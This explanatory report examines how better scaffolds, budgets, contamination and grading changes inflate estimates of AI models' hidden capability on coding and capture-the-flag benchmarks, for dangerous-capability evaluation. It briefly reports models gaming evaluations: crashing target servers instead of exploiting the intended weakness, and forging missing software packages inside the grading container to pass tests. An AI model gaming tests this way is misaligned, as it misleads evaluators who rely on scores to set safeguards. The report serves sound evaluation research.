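# Why better scaffolds can make an AI model's hidden capability look larger than it is

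## What does a higher score from a better scaffold claim to show?

A benchmark for an AI model is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When a language model only has to answer questions, the score depends almost entirely on the model and the wording of the question. But repairing software or breaking into a test server takes many steps, and a language model by itself produces only text. For these tasks it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, prompts and memory, and repeatedly runs the commands it writes and feeds the results back. Many writers call the scaffold a harness or a wrapper.

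A score on such tasks therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and either can change. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on a software-engineering benchmark. The model had solved 1.31% of the tasks with a scaffold that did little more than fetch some likely files and ask for a fix in one go. With a much better scaffold, the same model solved 12.47%.

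The obvious interpretation of a higher score is that the model could already do the work and the earlier test missed it. People who test models for dangerous abilities have reason to take this possibility seriously, since their own tests may be missing abilities too. Whether it is correct depends on what else changed between the two tests.

### One turn of the loop

The basic loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). They showed a language model, without training it further, a few worked examples in which thoughts, actions and observations alternate. A thought is text the model writes that does not affect its environment. An action is a command that the scaffold carries out, and an observation is the result. The scaffold adds all three to the context, which is the text the model receives as input at the next step, and the cycle repeats.

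SWE-agent runs the same loop on program code. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the model has opened a file of 3,093 lines. The scaffold shows it a short window of numbered lines and says how many more are above and below. The model writes a thought (the code needs a check that all the powers are the same) and then a command that replaces lines 404 to 407 with new text. The scaffold checks the edit with a linter, a program that detects faulty syntax. If the linter finds a serious error, the scaffold discards the edit, shows the model the error and asks it to try again. Otherwise, the scaffold returns the edited passage as the next observation. The run ends when the model submits its work or the cost reaches four dollars.

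The tools, prompts and context handling in this small exchange make up much of what people mean by a "better scaffold". The tools are a file viewer, an edit command and a search command that returns at most 50 results. The prompts contain the instructions, the documentation of the commands and a demonstration. Context handling is needed because a long run soon fills the context with stale file listings, so SWE-agent shortens every observation older than the last five to a single line.

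Other scaffolds have the model write a plan before it acts, or start again after a failure. Some select among several answers. In one scaffold from METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model picked the best. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also list pre-written guidance documents, calls to other models and majority votes in their post on how much scaffolds affect performance.

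Coding scaffolds vary widely. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and found that seven rely mainly on the ReAct loop. Most combine several control schemes, such as repeated attempts, cycles of testing and repair, and tree search over candidate solutions. They give the model anywhere from zero to 37 tools. So a gap between scores from two scaffolds may reflect many differences in how the scaffolds work.

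A scaffold can change the text that enters the model, the commands the model may issue, how often it runs, and which of its outputs are used as the answer. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Picking the best of many outputs can raise a score without making any single output better.

### From a bug report to a score

Most of the evidence on scaffolds and software comes from SWE-bench and its successors. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original *SWE-bench* from the history of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users there report faults or request features in "issues", and developers respond with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. The team collected 2,294 cases from 12 Python projects. In each case, a pull request resolved an issue and also edited the project's tests.

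For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase from before the repair. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the codebase has about 438,000 lines. The developers' own fixes change about 33 lines on average, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the work. The model must return a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change.

The grader then applies the patch and runs tests that were not part of the model's input. At least one of these tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. Others, a median of 51 per task, check that the patch has not broken something that used to work. The task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the share of tasks solved. With one attempt per task, this score is called pass@1. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts.

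SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human developers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests, though Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 harder tasks from 41 projects. The benchmark's makers keep 858 of these tasks private so that they can later check for overfitting to the public ones. Terminal-Bench goes beyond bug fixing. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes it as 89 command-line jobs, such as compiling code or configuring a system, each with an instruction, an isolated environment, a set of tests and a reference solution.

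### From a server to a flag

Capture-the-flag exercises, or CTFs, began as contests for human hackers. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a security weakness, and a solver proves success by submitting the flag.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) describe a typical case in *Cybench*. The model gets a terminal, the address of a server and a copy of the server's source files. The copy contains a dummy flag, and only the running server holds the real one. The code has two faults. The login page exposes a user name and password, and the check on the one-time code compares values so loosely that it accepts a true-or-false value in place of the code. A solver who exploits both faults gets the flag from the server. The grader awards 1 if the submitted string matches the stored flag or if the real flag appears in the output of one of the model's commands, and 0 otherwise.

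In a CTF task, the solver is given an environment and returns a string, whereas in a SWE-bench task it is given a codebase and returns a patch. Checking for a string match is easy and the result is hard to dispute, but a match doesn't show how the solver got the string.

Cybersecurity tests differ in whether a model can try again after a wrong answer. In Cybench's unguided mode, submitting an answer ends the run. The InterCode set-up in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) gives the model feedback on a wrong flag and lets it try again.

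Three CTF benchmarks recur in the literature on scaffolds:

- InterCode-CTF, from Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform at high-school level.
- NYU CTF Bench, from Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, has 200 challenges from the yearly contest of New York University, which the team checked by hand to make sure that they still work.
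- Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, the easiest of which took the first human team 2 minutes and the hardest almost 25 hours.

### The inference from score to capability

A model's latent capability is what the fixed model could do on a kind of task if someone prompted and equipped it well. Elicitation means getting a fixed model to show capability it already has, without giving it answers or changing the test. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's measured score and the score it would reach with good elicitation. The raw gain is a later published score minus an earlier one, before any correction.

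With those in hand, the argument from a better scaffold runs as follows.

1. The model's weights did not change between the first test and the second.
2. The score rose when someone built a better scaffold.
3. A scaffold only lets a model act; it contributes no skill or answers of its own.
4. So the model had the capability all along.
5. So the first test missed it, by at least the raw gain.

People usually leave the third step unstated, but the argument depends mostly on it. If it holds, the raw gain is a lower bound on the elicitation gap, because an even better scaffold might add more. If part of the gain came from something other than the model's existing skill, the raw gain can exceed the true gap and make the model's hidden capability look larger than it is.

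The argument is right, at least, that a low score under a poor scaffold is weak evidence of inability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, calls a statement about what a model can do "really just a claim about a testing configuration" unless it comes with a description of how the testers drew out that capability.

Underestimating a model on a coding benchmark does little harm, because a better scaffold can raise the score later and correct the record. The same mistake is more serious in tests for dangerous capability. An evaluator who asks whether a model could help carry out a serious cyberattack has to decide before release, using the scaffold available at the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how a developer could deploy a model widely and then learn, when someone discovers a new technique,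 that the safeguards were too weak for what the model could do. It also acknowledges that elicitation has no clear end point, since some further improvement is always possible.

One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testers to bring out the capability in question by fine-tuning the model or by prompting and scaffolding it, and to allow for the resources a real attacker would have. Even then, if a task is dangerous or nobody has scored it with a better scaffold, the evaluator sees only the original score and not the one a better scaffold would give.

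Evaluators can use past gains on other tasks to estimate how much a better scaffold would improve today's result. If better scaffolds once added ten points on a public benchmark, an evaluator might assume that a similar amount is missing from today's result and treat the model as that much stronger. METR ran its 2024 experiments to inform this kind of safety margin. Davidson and colleagues had expressed such gains in 2023 as multiples of training compute, a unit that Eli and Joel adopted in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. The steep rise in published InterCode-CTF scores could also inform an estimate. If the past gains are inflated, a margin based on them will be inflated too.

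Informed people disagree about how much hidden capability there is to find. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one participant doubted that the makers of commercial coding scaffolds could get massively better SWE-bench scores even if they tried. By "massively", the participant meant a gain as large as the step from one generation of Anthropic's Sonnet models to the next. Redwood Research, in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". That seems fair, and it is a reason to look closely at where the measured gains came from.

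### What else can raise the score

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) complained in *SWE-rebench* that SWE-bench scores reflect both the model's ability and other factors, including heavily engineered prompts, retries, exposure to the tasks in training, and teams reporting the best of several attempts as if it were a single attempt. Their complaints and a few related ones can be grouped into four rival explanations for a higher score.

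- Benchmark tuning: the builders shape a scaffold to features of one benchmark that do not recur in the wider class of tasks.
- Leaked answers: the tasks or solutions were in the model's training data (contamination), or the model finds a solution during the test, for instance on the web or in a repository's history (answer lookup).
- More budget: the later run allows more tokens, turns, time, money or attempts for each task.
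- Changed grading or task selection: the later score rests on different tests, a different rule for success or a different subset of tasks, as when *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) leaves out InterCode-CTF tasks that it classes as unsolvable.

Each of these can be legitimate. Dropping a broken task improves a benchmark, and a real attacker may have a large budget. The mistake is to count the whole rise in score as capability that the first test failed to reveal.

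The possible causes of a higher score also often change at the same time. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, its test environments and its token limits in one release, and scores improved significantly. Epoch raised the version number and by default charts only results after the upgrade, which is good practice, but because the changes were made together, the scores can't be used to work out how much of the improvement came from the scaffold.

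In an older and starker case, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of database questions. It got 9.1% right in a single turn and 73.7% when it could see the output of its commands and had up to ten turns. Seeing the output is clearly elicitation, since it lets the model find out what the database contains and correct its mistakes. But the loop also stopped as soon as an answer earned full marks, so the model never had to judge when it was finished, and it had up to ten graded tries instead of one.

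There is a simpler trap as well, and it breaks the argument at its first step. Two published scores often come from different models. The SWE-agent paper sets its 12.47% against a previous best of 3.8%, but that earlier score belonged to Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, while the 12.47% belonged to GPT-4 Turbo. The paper's full results on SWE-bench allow a like-for-like comparison:

| Model | File retrieval, one answer | SWE-agent | Raw gain (points) | Average cost per solved task |
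|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 12.47% | 11.2 | $0.13, then $1.59 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 10.46% | 6.7 | $0.25, then $2.59 |

The headline comparison gives a gain of 8.7 points, but neither model improved by that amount. In this case, the figure understates the scaffold's effect on GPT-4 Turbo. When the later entry runs on a newer and stronger model, the comparison overstates the scaffold's effect, because part of the gain comes from the model. Studies of how coding agents behave have the same weakness. Rombaut points to one that compared a scaffold running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another running DeepSeek-V3, so there is no way to tell whether a difference came from the scaffold or the model.

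## Which part of a gain counts as elicitation, and how can it be measured?

To separate the possible causes of a higher score, it helps to write down everything that a score depends on. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, treat a run as a combination of model, scaffold, environment, stopping rule and grader. If we widen the stopping rule to the whole budget, count the environment as part of the tasks and add exposure to answers, we get

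score = f(M, S, B, E, T, G)

Here M is the exact version of the model, S the scaffold, B the budget, E the model's exposure to the answers (in training or during the test), T the set of tasks and G the grader. The score is an expected value (the average over many runs) because the same set-up rarely gives the same result twice.

In the raw gain, everything except the model may have changed:

raw gain = f(M, S₂, B₂, E₂, T₂, G₂) − f(M, S₁, B₁, E₁, T₁, G₁)

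The elicitation gain is the change when only the scaffold moves, on tasks whose answers the model has not seen and cannot find, with a grader that accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones:

elicitation gain = f(M, S₂, B, 0, T, G) − f(M, S₁, B, 0, T, G)

Leaked answers, a larger budget and changed grading or task selection each change a variable in the formula that should have been held fixed. Benchmark tuning is harder to see in the formula because it changes only S, but the size of the gain depends on T. The tasks therefore have to represent the wider class and be ones that the scaffold's builders did not work on. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) gives the statistical reason: if a scaffold has run on only one benchmark, the data alone can't separate its general effect from its fit to that benchmark.

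A new scaffold can also change the model's exposure to answers. One of the official scaffolds for τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, gives the model worked examples. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that some of these examples overlap with the benchmark's test tasks, so switching to that scaffold changes both S and E. Moghadasi and Ghaderi treat contamination as a separate matter that explains how high scores are, while poor descriptions of the set-up explain why they differ. This is roughly right for solutions memorised in training, which can raise the old and new scores alike, but wrong for a scaffold that supplies answers.

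Published reports often don't contain enough detail to fill in the formula. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two scores on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they knew that the scaffolds differed but not whether the scores were comparable. They then scored eight papers that introduce benchmarks for multi-step tasks on how fully each described its runs. The average was 0.38 out of 1, and none gave the cost of running the models. The average is rough because one person did the scoring in a single pass, but the absence of cost figures doesn't depend on the scorer's judgment.

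### The order of counting

Suppose that the reports are complete and only the scaffold and the budget changed. Here is an invented example with one model, one set of clean tasks and one grader:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 30% | 45% |
| New scaffold | 40% | 60% |

An early report gives the 30% and a later one gives the 60%, so the raw gain is 30 points. The scaffold's share of that gain can correctly be calculated as either 10 or 15 points, depending on which change we make first. If we change the scaffold first, the score rises from 30% to 40%, so the scaffold adds 10 points and the budget adds the other 20. If we raise the budget first, the score rises from 30% to 45%, and the new scaffold then adds 15.

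The order in which the changes are added matters because the scaffold and the budget interact. The scaffold alone adds 10 points and the larger budget alone adds 15, but together they add 30. The extra 5 points may appear because the new scaffold keeps a long run organised and so makes better use of the additional tokens. Averaging over the two orders gives the scaffold 12.5 points and the budget 17.5. These averages are called Shapley values and come from a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff. With more than two changes, one averages each change's contribution over every possible order.

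The average is a fair way to split the 5 points, but it is a convention, and no further experiment could show that one split is correct. Reporting the 10, the 15 and the 5 separately is more informative. Someone who has only the two published scores can't calculate any of this, because the other two cells of the table are missing.

Engineers often use a shortcut called ablation, in which they remove one component from the finished system, rerun the test and credit the component with the drop in score. In the example, going back to the old scaffold lowers the score by 15 points and going back to the small budget lowers it by 20, so the credits add up to 35 points even though the total gain was 30.

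Ablation errs in the opposite direction when components can stand in for each other. Suppose a search tool and a map of the codebase are each enough to find the faulty file. Removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit, even though removing both would ruin the result. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this failure in a system where every role has an identical copy, so when one copy is removed, the other does its work.

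Testing components in combination avoids this problem. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 questions that require facts from several documents. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177 and planning had one of −0.029, meaning that planning lowered the score on average. A prompt to reflect after each step had a value of almost zero (0.004). However, adding reflection to tool use alone lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 and raised the score of a larger model from the same family from 0.369 to 0.441. The gain credited to a component therefore depends on the model as well as on the other components.

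Liu also reports that a formula that adds a fixed amount for each component explained 92% of the variation between the 32 combinations and predicted left-out combinations better than a formula with a term for every pair. This makes interactions look less important, and if it held generally, one could measure each component separately and add up the results. I would not rely on it, because tool use dominates the variation in these data and 32 averages are very few for estimating the 16 numbers in the larger formula.

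How much credit a component gets also depends on what replaces it. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), removing the role that writes code from some multi-model systems lowered their success on a programming benchmark by more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while improving the same role's prompt added only 0.02 to 0.03. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) found that the Shapley values shifted when a different model was the baseline, though the ranking of the tested models stayed largely the same.

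The same choice comes up when researchers compare many models and scaffolds at once. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into the model's effect, the scaffold's effect, the interaction between them, and the variation between repeated runs. Its "harness share" adds the whole interaction to the scaffold's own effect. The interaction could equally count toward the model's effect, so the harness share is a generous figure for the scaffold.

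### Is extra compute elicitation?

In the invented example, the budget earned more than the scaffold. Whether its 17.5 points also count as elicitation is a matter of dispute.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has made a good case that gains from a larger token budget count as elicitation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes capability as a curve that rises with compute, so a score at one budget is only one point on it. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in the institute's collection of short cyber exercises only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. Tasks that would take a skilled human longer also take a model more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) likens a tight budget to testing a human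 expert under severe time pressure. On this view, the model already had the ability, and the limit hid it just as a poor scaffold would.

But the token limit kept both scaffolds from showing it. If the old scaffold would have reached 45% with more tokens, 15 points of the gain came from the larger budget rather than the new scaffold. This matters when an evaluator uses past gains to set a safety margin, because an evaluator who already tests with a large budget and then adds the full 30 points counts the effect of the budget twice.

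Extra compute is a confound if we ask what the scaffold unlocked, but it is legitimate if we ask what a well-funded user could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues similarly distinguish between results at high budgets, which are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at low budgets, which are informative about how easily people with few resources could misuse a model. For either purpose, a gain needs to be reported with its budget. For example, a report should say that the scaffold adds 10 points at the small budget and 15 at the large one, rather than give only the average of 12.5.

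Whether two scaffolds have the same budget depends on the unit used to measure it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) limits every run to 50 steps. A scaffold that proposes eight actions at each step and picks the best will use far more tokens within that limit than a scaffold that proposes one. An equal step limit therefore favours the scaffold that uses more tokens per step. Tokens or dollars are better units for comparing what users get for what they spend.

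Repeated tries also raise the question of whether the model is told if it was right. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main tests both ways. In one condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether each answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first fully correct one. An attacker who tries a stolen password finds out at once whether it works, so this feedback can be realistic in a security test. A programmer fixing a bug usually has no hidden tests to consult, so in a coding test the feedback gives the model help that its users would lack.

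### Repairs and powerful tools

Some gains come from fixing a broken test. In its example guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with the model's ability and has an easy fix that works for nearly all kinds of task. For example, a scaffold might accidentally cut off the task instructions. METR recommends fixing such failures even during the final test, by running the task again or counting the run as a success. It says testers should try to overcome "real" failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, on development tasks, but leave them alone if they appear in the final test.

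The argument for counting a repair as elicitation is that the model hasn't failed the task if it never received the full instructions, so the score after the repair is the first proper measurement of what it can do. The argument against is that the gain measures the effect of one team's mistake. It shows that the old score was wrong, but an evaluator without that bug has no reason to expect the same gain. The gain therefore can't be used to estimate how much a competent evaluation would miss.

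It makes sense to sort repairs by where the fault was. If a library was missing from the test environment, the testers should restore it and run both scaffolds again, so that the comparison excludes the effect of the repair. If the fault was in the old scaffold's own code, the repair is part of the new scaffold's gain, but the report should list it separately. Some cases will remain unclear. For example, METR does not treat a browsing tool's failure on one unusual website as a bug that can be patched freely, because special code for that site could be overfitting.

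Repairs can also bias a score upwards, since testers have more reason to investigate failures than successes. METR's guidelines cover undeserved successes, for example when a bug gives a wrong solution a high mark. They set stricter conditions for overturning these, because a developer that wants its model to look safe could declare many successes invalid. This is sensible in a safety test but makes the procedure less suitable for measuring a gain. METR had not tried the full procedure when it published the guidelines, and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

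Tools that do the hard step themselves are harder to classify. Some cryptography challenges rely on the difficulty of factoring a large number, but a model can look up the factors if the number is in FactorDB, a public database of known factorisations. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists this as a legitimate use of the internet in such challenges. Human contestants do the same, and so would an attacker. Knowing that the database exists and recognising when to use it are also part of the skill.

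However, the database doesn't help with a number that nobody has factored. If the challenge's number is in the database only because earlier contestants added it, looking it up is close to finding the answer online. More generally, when a scaffold contains a program that finds and exploits the weakness by itself, a high score reflects the program's skill, so the gain is not evidence of hidden capability in the model.

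Two checks help show whether a tool elicits the model's capability or adds capability of its own. An evaluator can test whether the tool still works on new tasks of the same kind, and can run it with a much weaker model or a fixed script in place of the model. If the score hardly falls after that replacement, most of it came from the tool. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could achieve should still keep the tool if attackers could get it too, but should describe the result as the capability of the whole system.

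### A controlled comparison

A sound measurement starts with one fixed version of the model. A model's public name doesn't guarantee this, because companies sometimes redirect the same name to a different version without notice, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out. Testers should therefore rerun the old scaffold alongside the new one rather than rely on a score from an old paper.

Next, they should test every scaffold at every budget, to fill in every cell of a table like the one above. Good recent studies do part of this. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* tests each of three models with each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but at only one step limit. McFadyen and colleagues test each of six models on each of five benchmarks over a wide range of budgets, but with only one scaffold. Neither design could show how a scaffold's effect changes with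 the budget.

Filling in the full table need not take much more compute. McFadyen and colleagues plot success against the tokens used so far, so one long run also gives the score at every smaller budget. Long runs with two scaffolds would then give a curve for each. This shortcut is less reliable when the scaffold shows the model how many tokens remain, because a model given a small budget may work differently from the start.

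The builders also need to develop the scaffold on different tasks from the ones used for the final score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of public AI-testing bodies, calls skipping this step one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends a three-way split: two to five tasks for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for a final test that evaluators don't look at until tuning is over. The split also guards against picking a scaffold variant that did well on the development tasks only by luck.

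The guidance mainly covers simpler tests than those in this report, though it states that many of the practices carry over. Its percentages are a rule of thumb and work badly for small benchmarks. Of Cybench's 40 tasks, only 8 to 12 would be left for the final test, so a single task would move the score by 8 to 12 percentage points. A separate set of new tasks would make a better final test.

The same grader should score the old and new runs. NAAIMES distinguishes between how a model produces its outputs and how evaluators judge them. Prompts and settings may vary between models if the aim is to get the best performance from each, but the scoring rules should always be the same. If the old patches or answers still exist, testers can regrade them without rerunning the model.

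Repeated runs are necessary because chance differences can be as large as the gain. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a test of 15 tasks in which changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. Another model scored 0.733 on one run and 0.867 on a repeat with identical settings, a difference of two tasks, or half the largest scaffold effect.

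Estimating an interaction takes even more data. If the invented example had 100 tasks, one run per cell, and independent attempts, each score would have a standard error of about 5 points. The interaction combines all four scores, so its standard error would be nearly 10 points, nearly twice the 5-point effect. Using the same tasks in every cell and repeating runs both reduce the error, but a small study still can't estimate interactions precisely.

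Finally, reviewers have to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did, to see how it got its score. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its makers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of their Cybench logs and at least 4.8% of logs from another cyber benchmark, where models crashed the target server instead of using the intended weakness. A 0.3% rate would hardly affect a 10-point gain, but a 4.8% rate might. Reviewers comparing scaffolds should report the rate for each one separately, since a new tool may allow a shortcut that the old scaffold didn't.

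### The UK protocol against the four confounds

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes a checklist that the institute's researchers use across their work on cyber, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. It calls for a suitable baseline, a specific type of analysis and a pilot study. Researchers also look for and fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help. They report negative as well as positive results, in a consistent format. Reporting negative results is especially useful because a literature made up only of successful scaffolds would exaggerate what scaffolds usually add.

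The protocol deals best with benchmark tuning. Under it, researchers should avoid data leakage and properly handle differences between development and test tasks. NAAIMES cites AISI's work for the three-way split. However, a split within one benchmark detects only when a scaffold fits particular tasks, not when it fits features common to the whole benchmark, such as the format of its flags or the layout of its files, because the held-out tasks have the same features.

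The rule against data leakage, which keeps the researchers' development tasks separate from their test tasks, only partly addresses the problem of leaked answers. The model may still have seen solutions in its training data, or it may find a walkthrough during the test. Transcript review is the natural remedy for walkthroughs found during the test, and AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a separate post on it from October 2025.

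AISI's protocol counts generating several answers and choosing the best as elicitation, along with having several copies of a model debate each other, though both use more compute. AISI also notes that malicious actors differ in the computing resources they can afford, and an evaluator could use this to choose realistic budgets. Counting these methods as elicitation suits an institute whose stated priority is to avoid underestimating dangerous abilities. But a researcher could follow the protocol and report a gain that came largely from compute, unless the baseline had the same budget.

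Task selection and changes in grading get the least attention. A proper baseline implies that old and new runs use the same tasks and the same grader, but the post does not state this explicitly. The 2026 guidance from NAAIMES, a network that includes the UK, does so for the grader. For the tasks, researchers would still have to fix the list before the first run and publish the score for the full list beside the score for any subset they prefer.

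## How much does the scaffold matter when the model is held fixed?

Researchers who change only a model's scaffold have measured performance gaps from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points. The small gaps mostly come from comparing well-built general scaffolds, while many of the large ones come from a scaffold that works badly with a particular model or kind of task.

### Small gaps between general scaffolds

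METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It mostly uses two scaffolds of its own, the plain ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals. Sceptics asked whether METR would get much better results from Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. In February 2026 METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

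METR compared the scaffolds over many bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the test results, to see how far a finding could be due to chance. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, about the same as a coin toss. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of samples, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant. These percentages measure how sure one can be about which scaffold is better, not how much better it is, so either scaffold in each pair could still have a moderate advantage. METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference for these two models.

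Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Because Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near that limit, METR ran it again with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. METR also checked the runs for cheating and regraded some correct answers that its scoring code had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks.

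The comparison somewhat favored METR's scaffolds over the companies' own. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so METR compared Claude Code and Codex with the stronger of its two scaffolds for each model. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may be better at using Codex. Claude Code and Codex are mostly used with a person watching, but these runs had no user, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help.

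In a larger experiment, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of a repaired SWE-Bench Pro. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit. Each cell below gives the share of all tasks solved, then the number solved from a hard subset of 51.

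| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6%, 43 | 96.6%, 44 | 96.4%, 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5%, 45 | 96.0%, 41 | 97.7%, 45 |
| Inkling | 89.9%, 29 | 84.1%, 21 | 91.6%, 32 |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the gaps are under two points. But Inkling's solve rate in Pi was 5.8 points lower than in mini-SWE-agent and 7.5 points lower than in OpenCode, and each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

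Every run had 50 minutes, no limit on tokens or turns, and no network access except to the model. But the researchers graded these runs in the same container that the model had used. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that a few models forged missing software packages in that container and passed, then failed when the same patch was applied to a clean copy. If one scaffold made such forgeries easier, its score would be slightly too high.

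Scaffolds with nearly equal scores also used different numbers of tokens. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

### What a 0.3% share of the variation means

Dan and colleagues also divided up the variation in whether a run succeeded. The task accounted for 31.7% of it, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%. The interaction between model and scaffold accounted for another 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs that none of these explained.

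A share of 0.29% sounds like proof that scaffolds don't matter, but by that standard the choice of model hardly matters either. The shares are small because a single pass or fail is such a noisy measurement. If the average solve rate is p, the variance of one pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), and a share of that variance converts to points as follows:

spread = √(share × p × (1 − p))

The spread here is a standard deviation, the typical distance of one scaffold's average from the overall average. Near a 50% solve rate, the scaffold's 0.29% gives a standard deviation of √(0.0029 × 0.25), or about 2.7 points, and the model's 2.65% gives about 8 points. With three scaffolds, a standard deviation of 2.7 points puts the best and worst about 6 points apart, which is enough to reorder a leaderboard.

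The 50% is hypothetical, since these models solved 84% to 98% of the tasks. At their average of 94%, the scaffold's share corresponds to 1.3 percentage points and the model's to about 4. Nobody has shown that the share would stay the same on harder tasks. Results on the hard subset suggest it might grow. Inkling solved 32 of those 51 tasks in OpenCode and 21 in Pi, a gap of 22 percentage points.

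A scaffold's average also hides how it does with particular models. Pi has the lowest average of the three scaffolds because of Inkling, yet GLM-5.3 got its highest score with Pi. An evaluator testing Inkling would want to know about the 7.5 points, which the 0.29% doesn't show.

### Large gaps on the same kinds of task

On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the gaps were much larger. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four models in four scaffolds, four times per task, with the same tool permissions, resource limits and stopping conditions. These are the average scores:

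| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 5.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% | 32.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 11.7 |

Even with only 45 tasks, a gap of 38 points is too large to be due to chance. Applying the same analysis to the published averages from both experiments gives different results. In the SWE-Bench Pro experiment, the model accounts for about 80% of the variation between averages, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction between them for 11%. In the table above, each of the three accounts for about a third.

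Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of scaffolds. Both experiments included Pi and OpenCode. If we keep only those two columns, the largest gap in the table falls from 38 points to 11. The very low scores come from running MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 in DeepAgents or in Codex, which OpenAI built for its own models.

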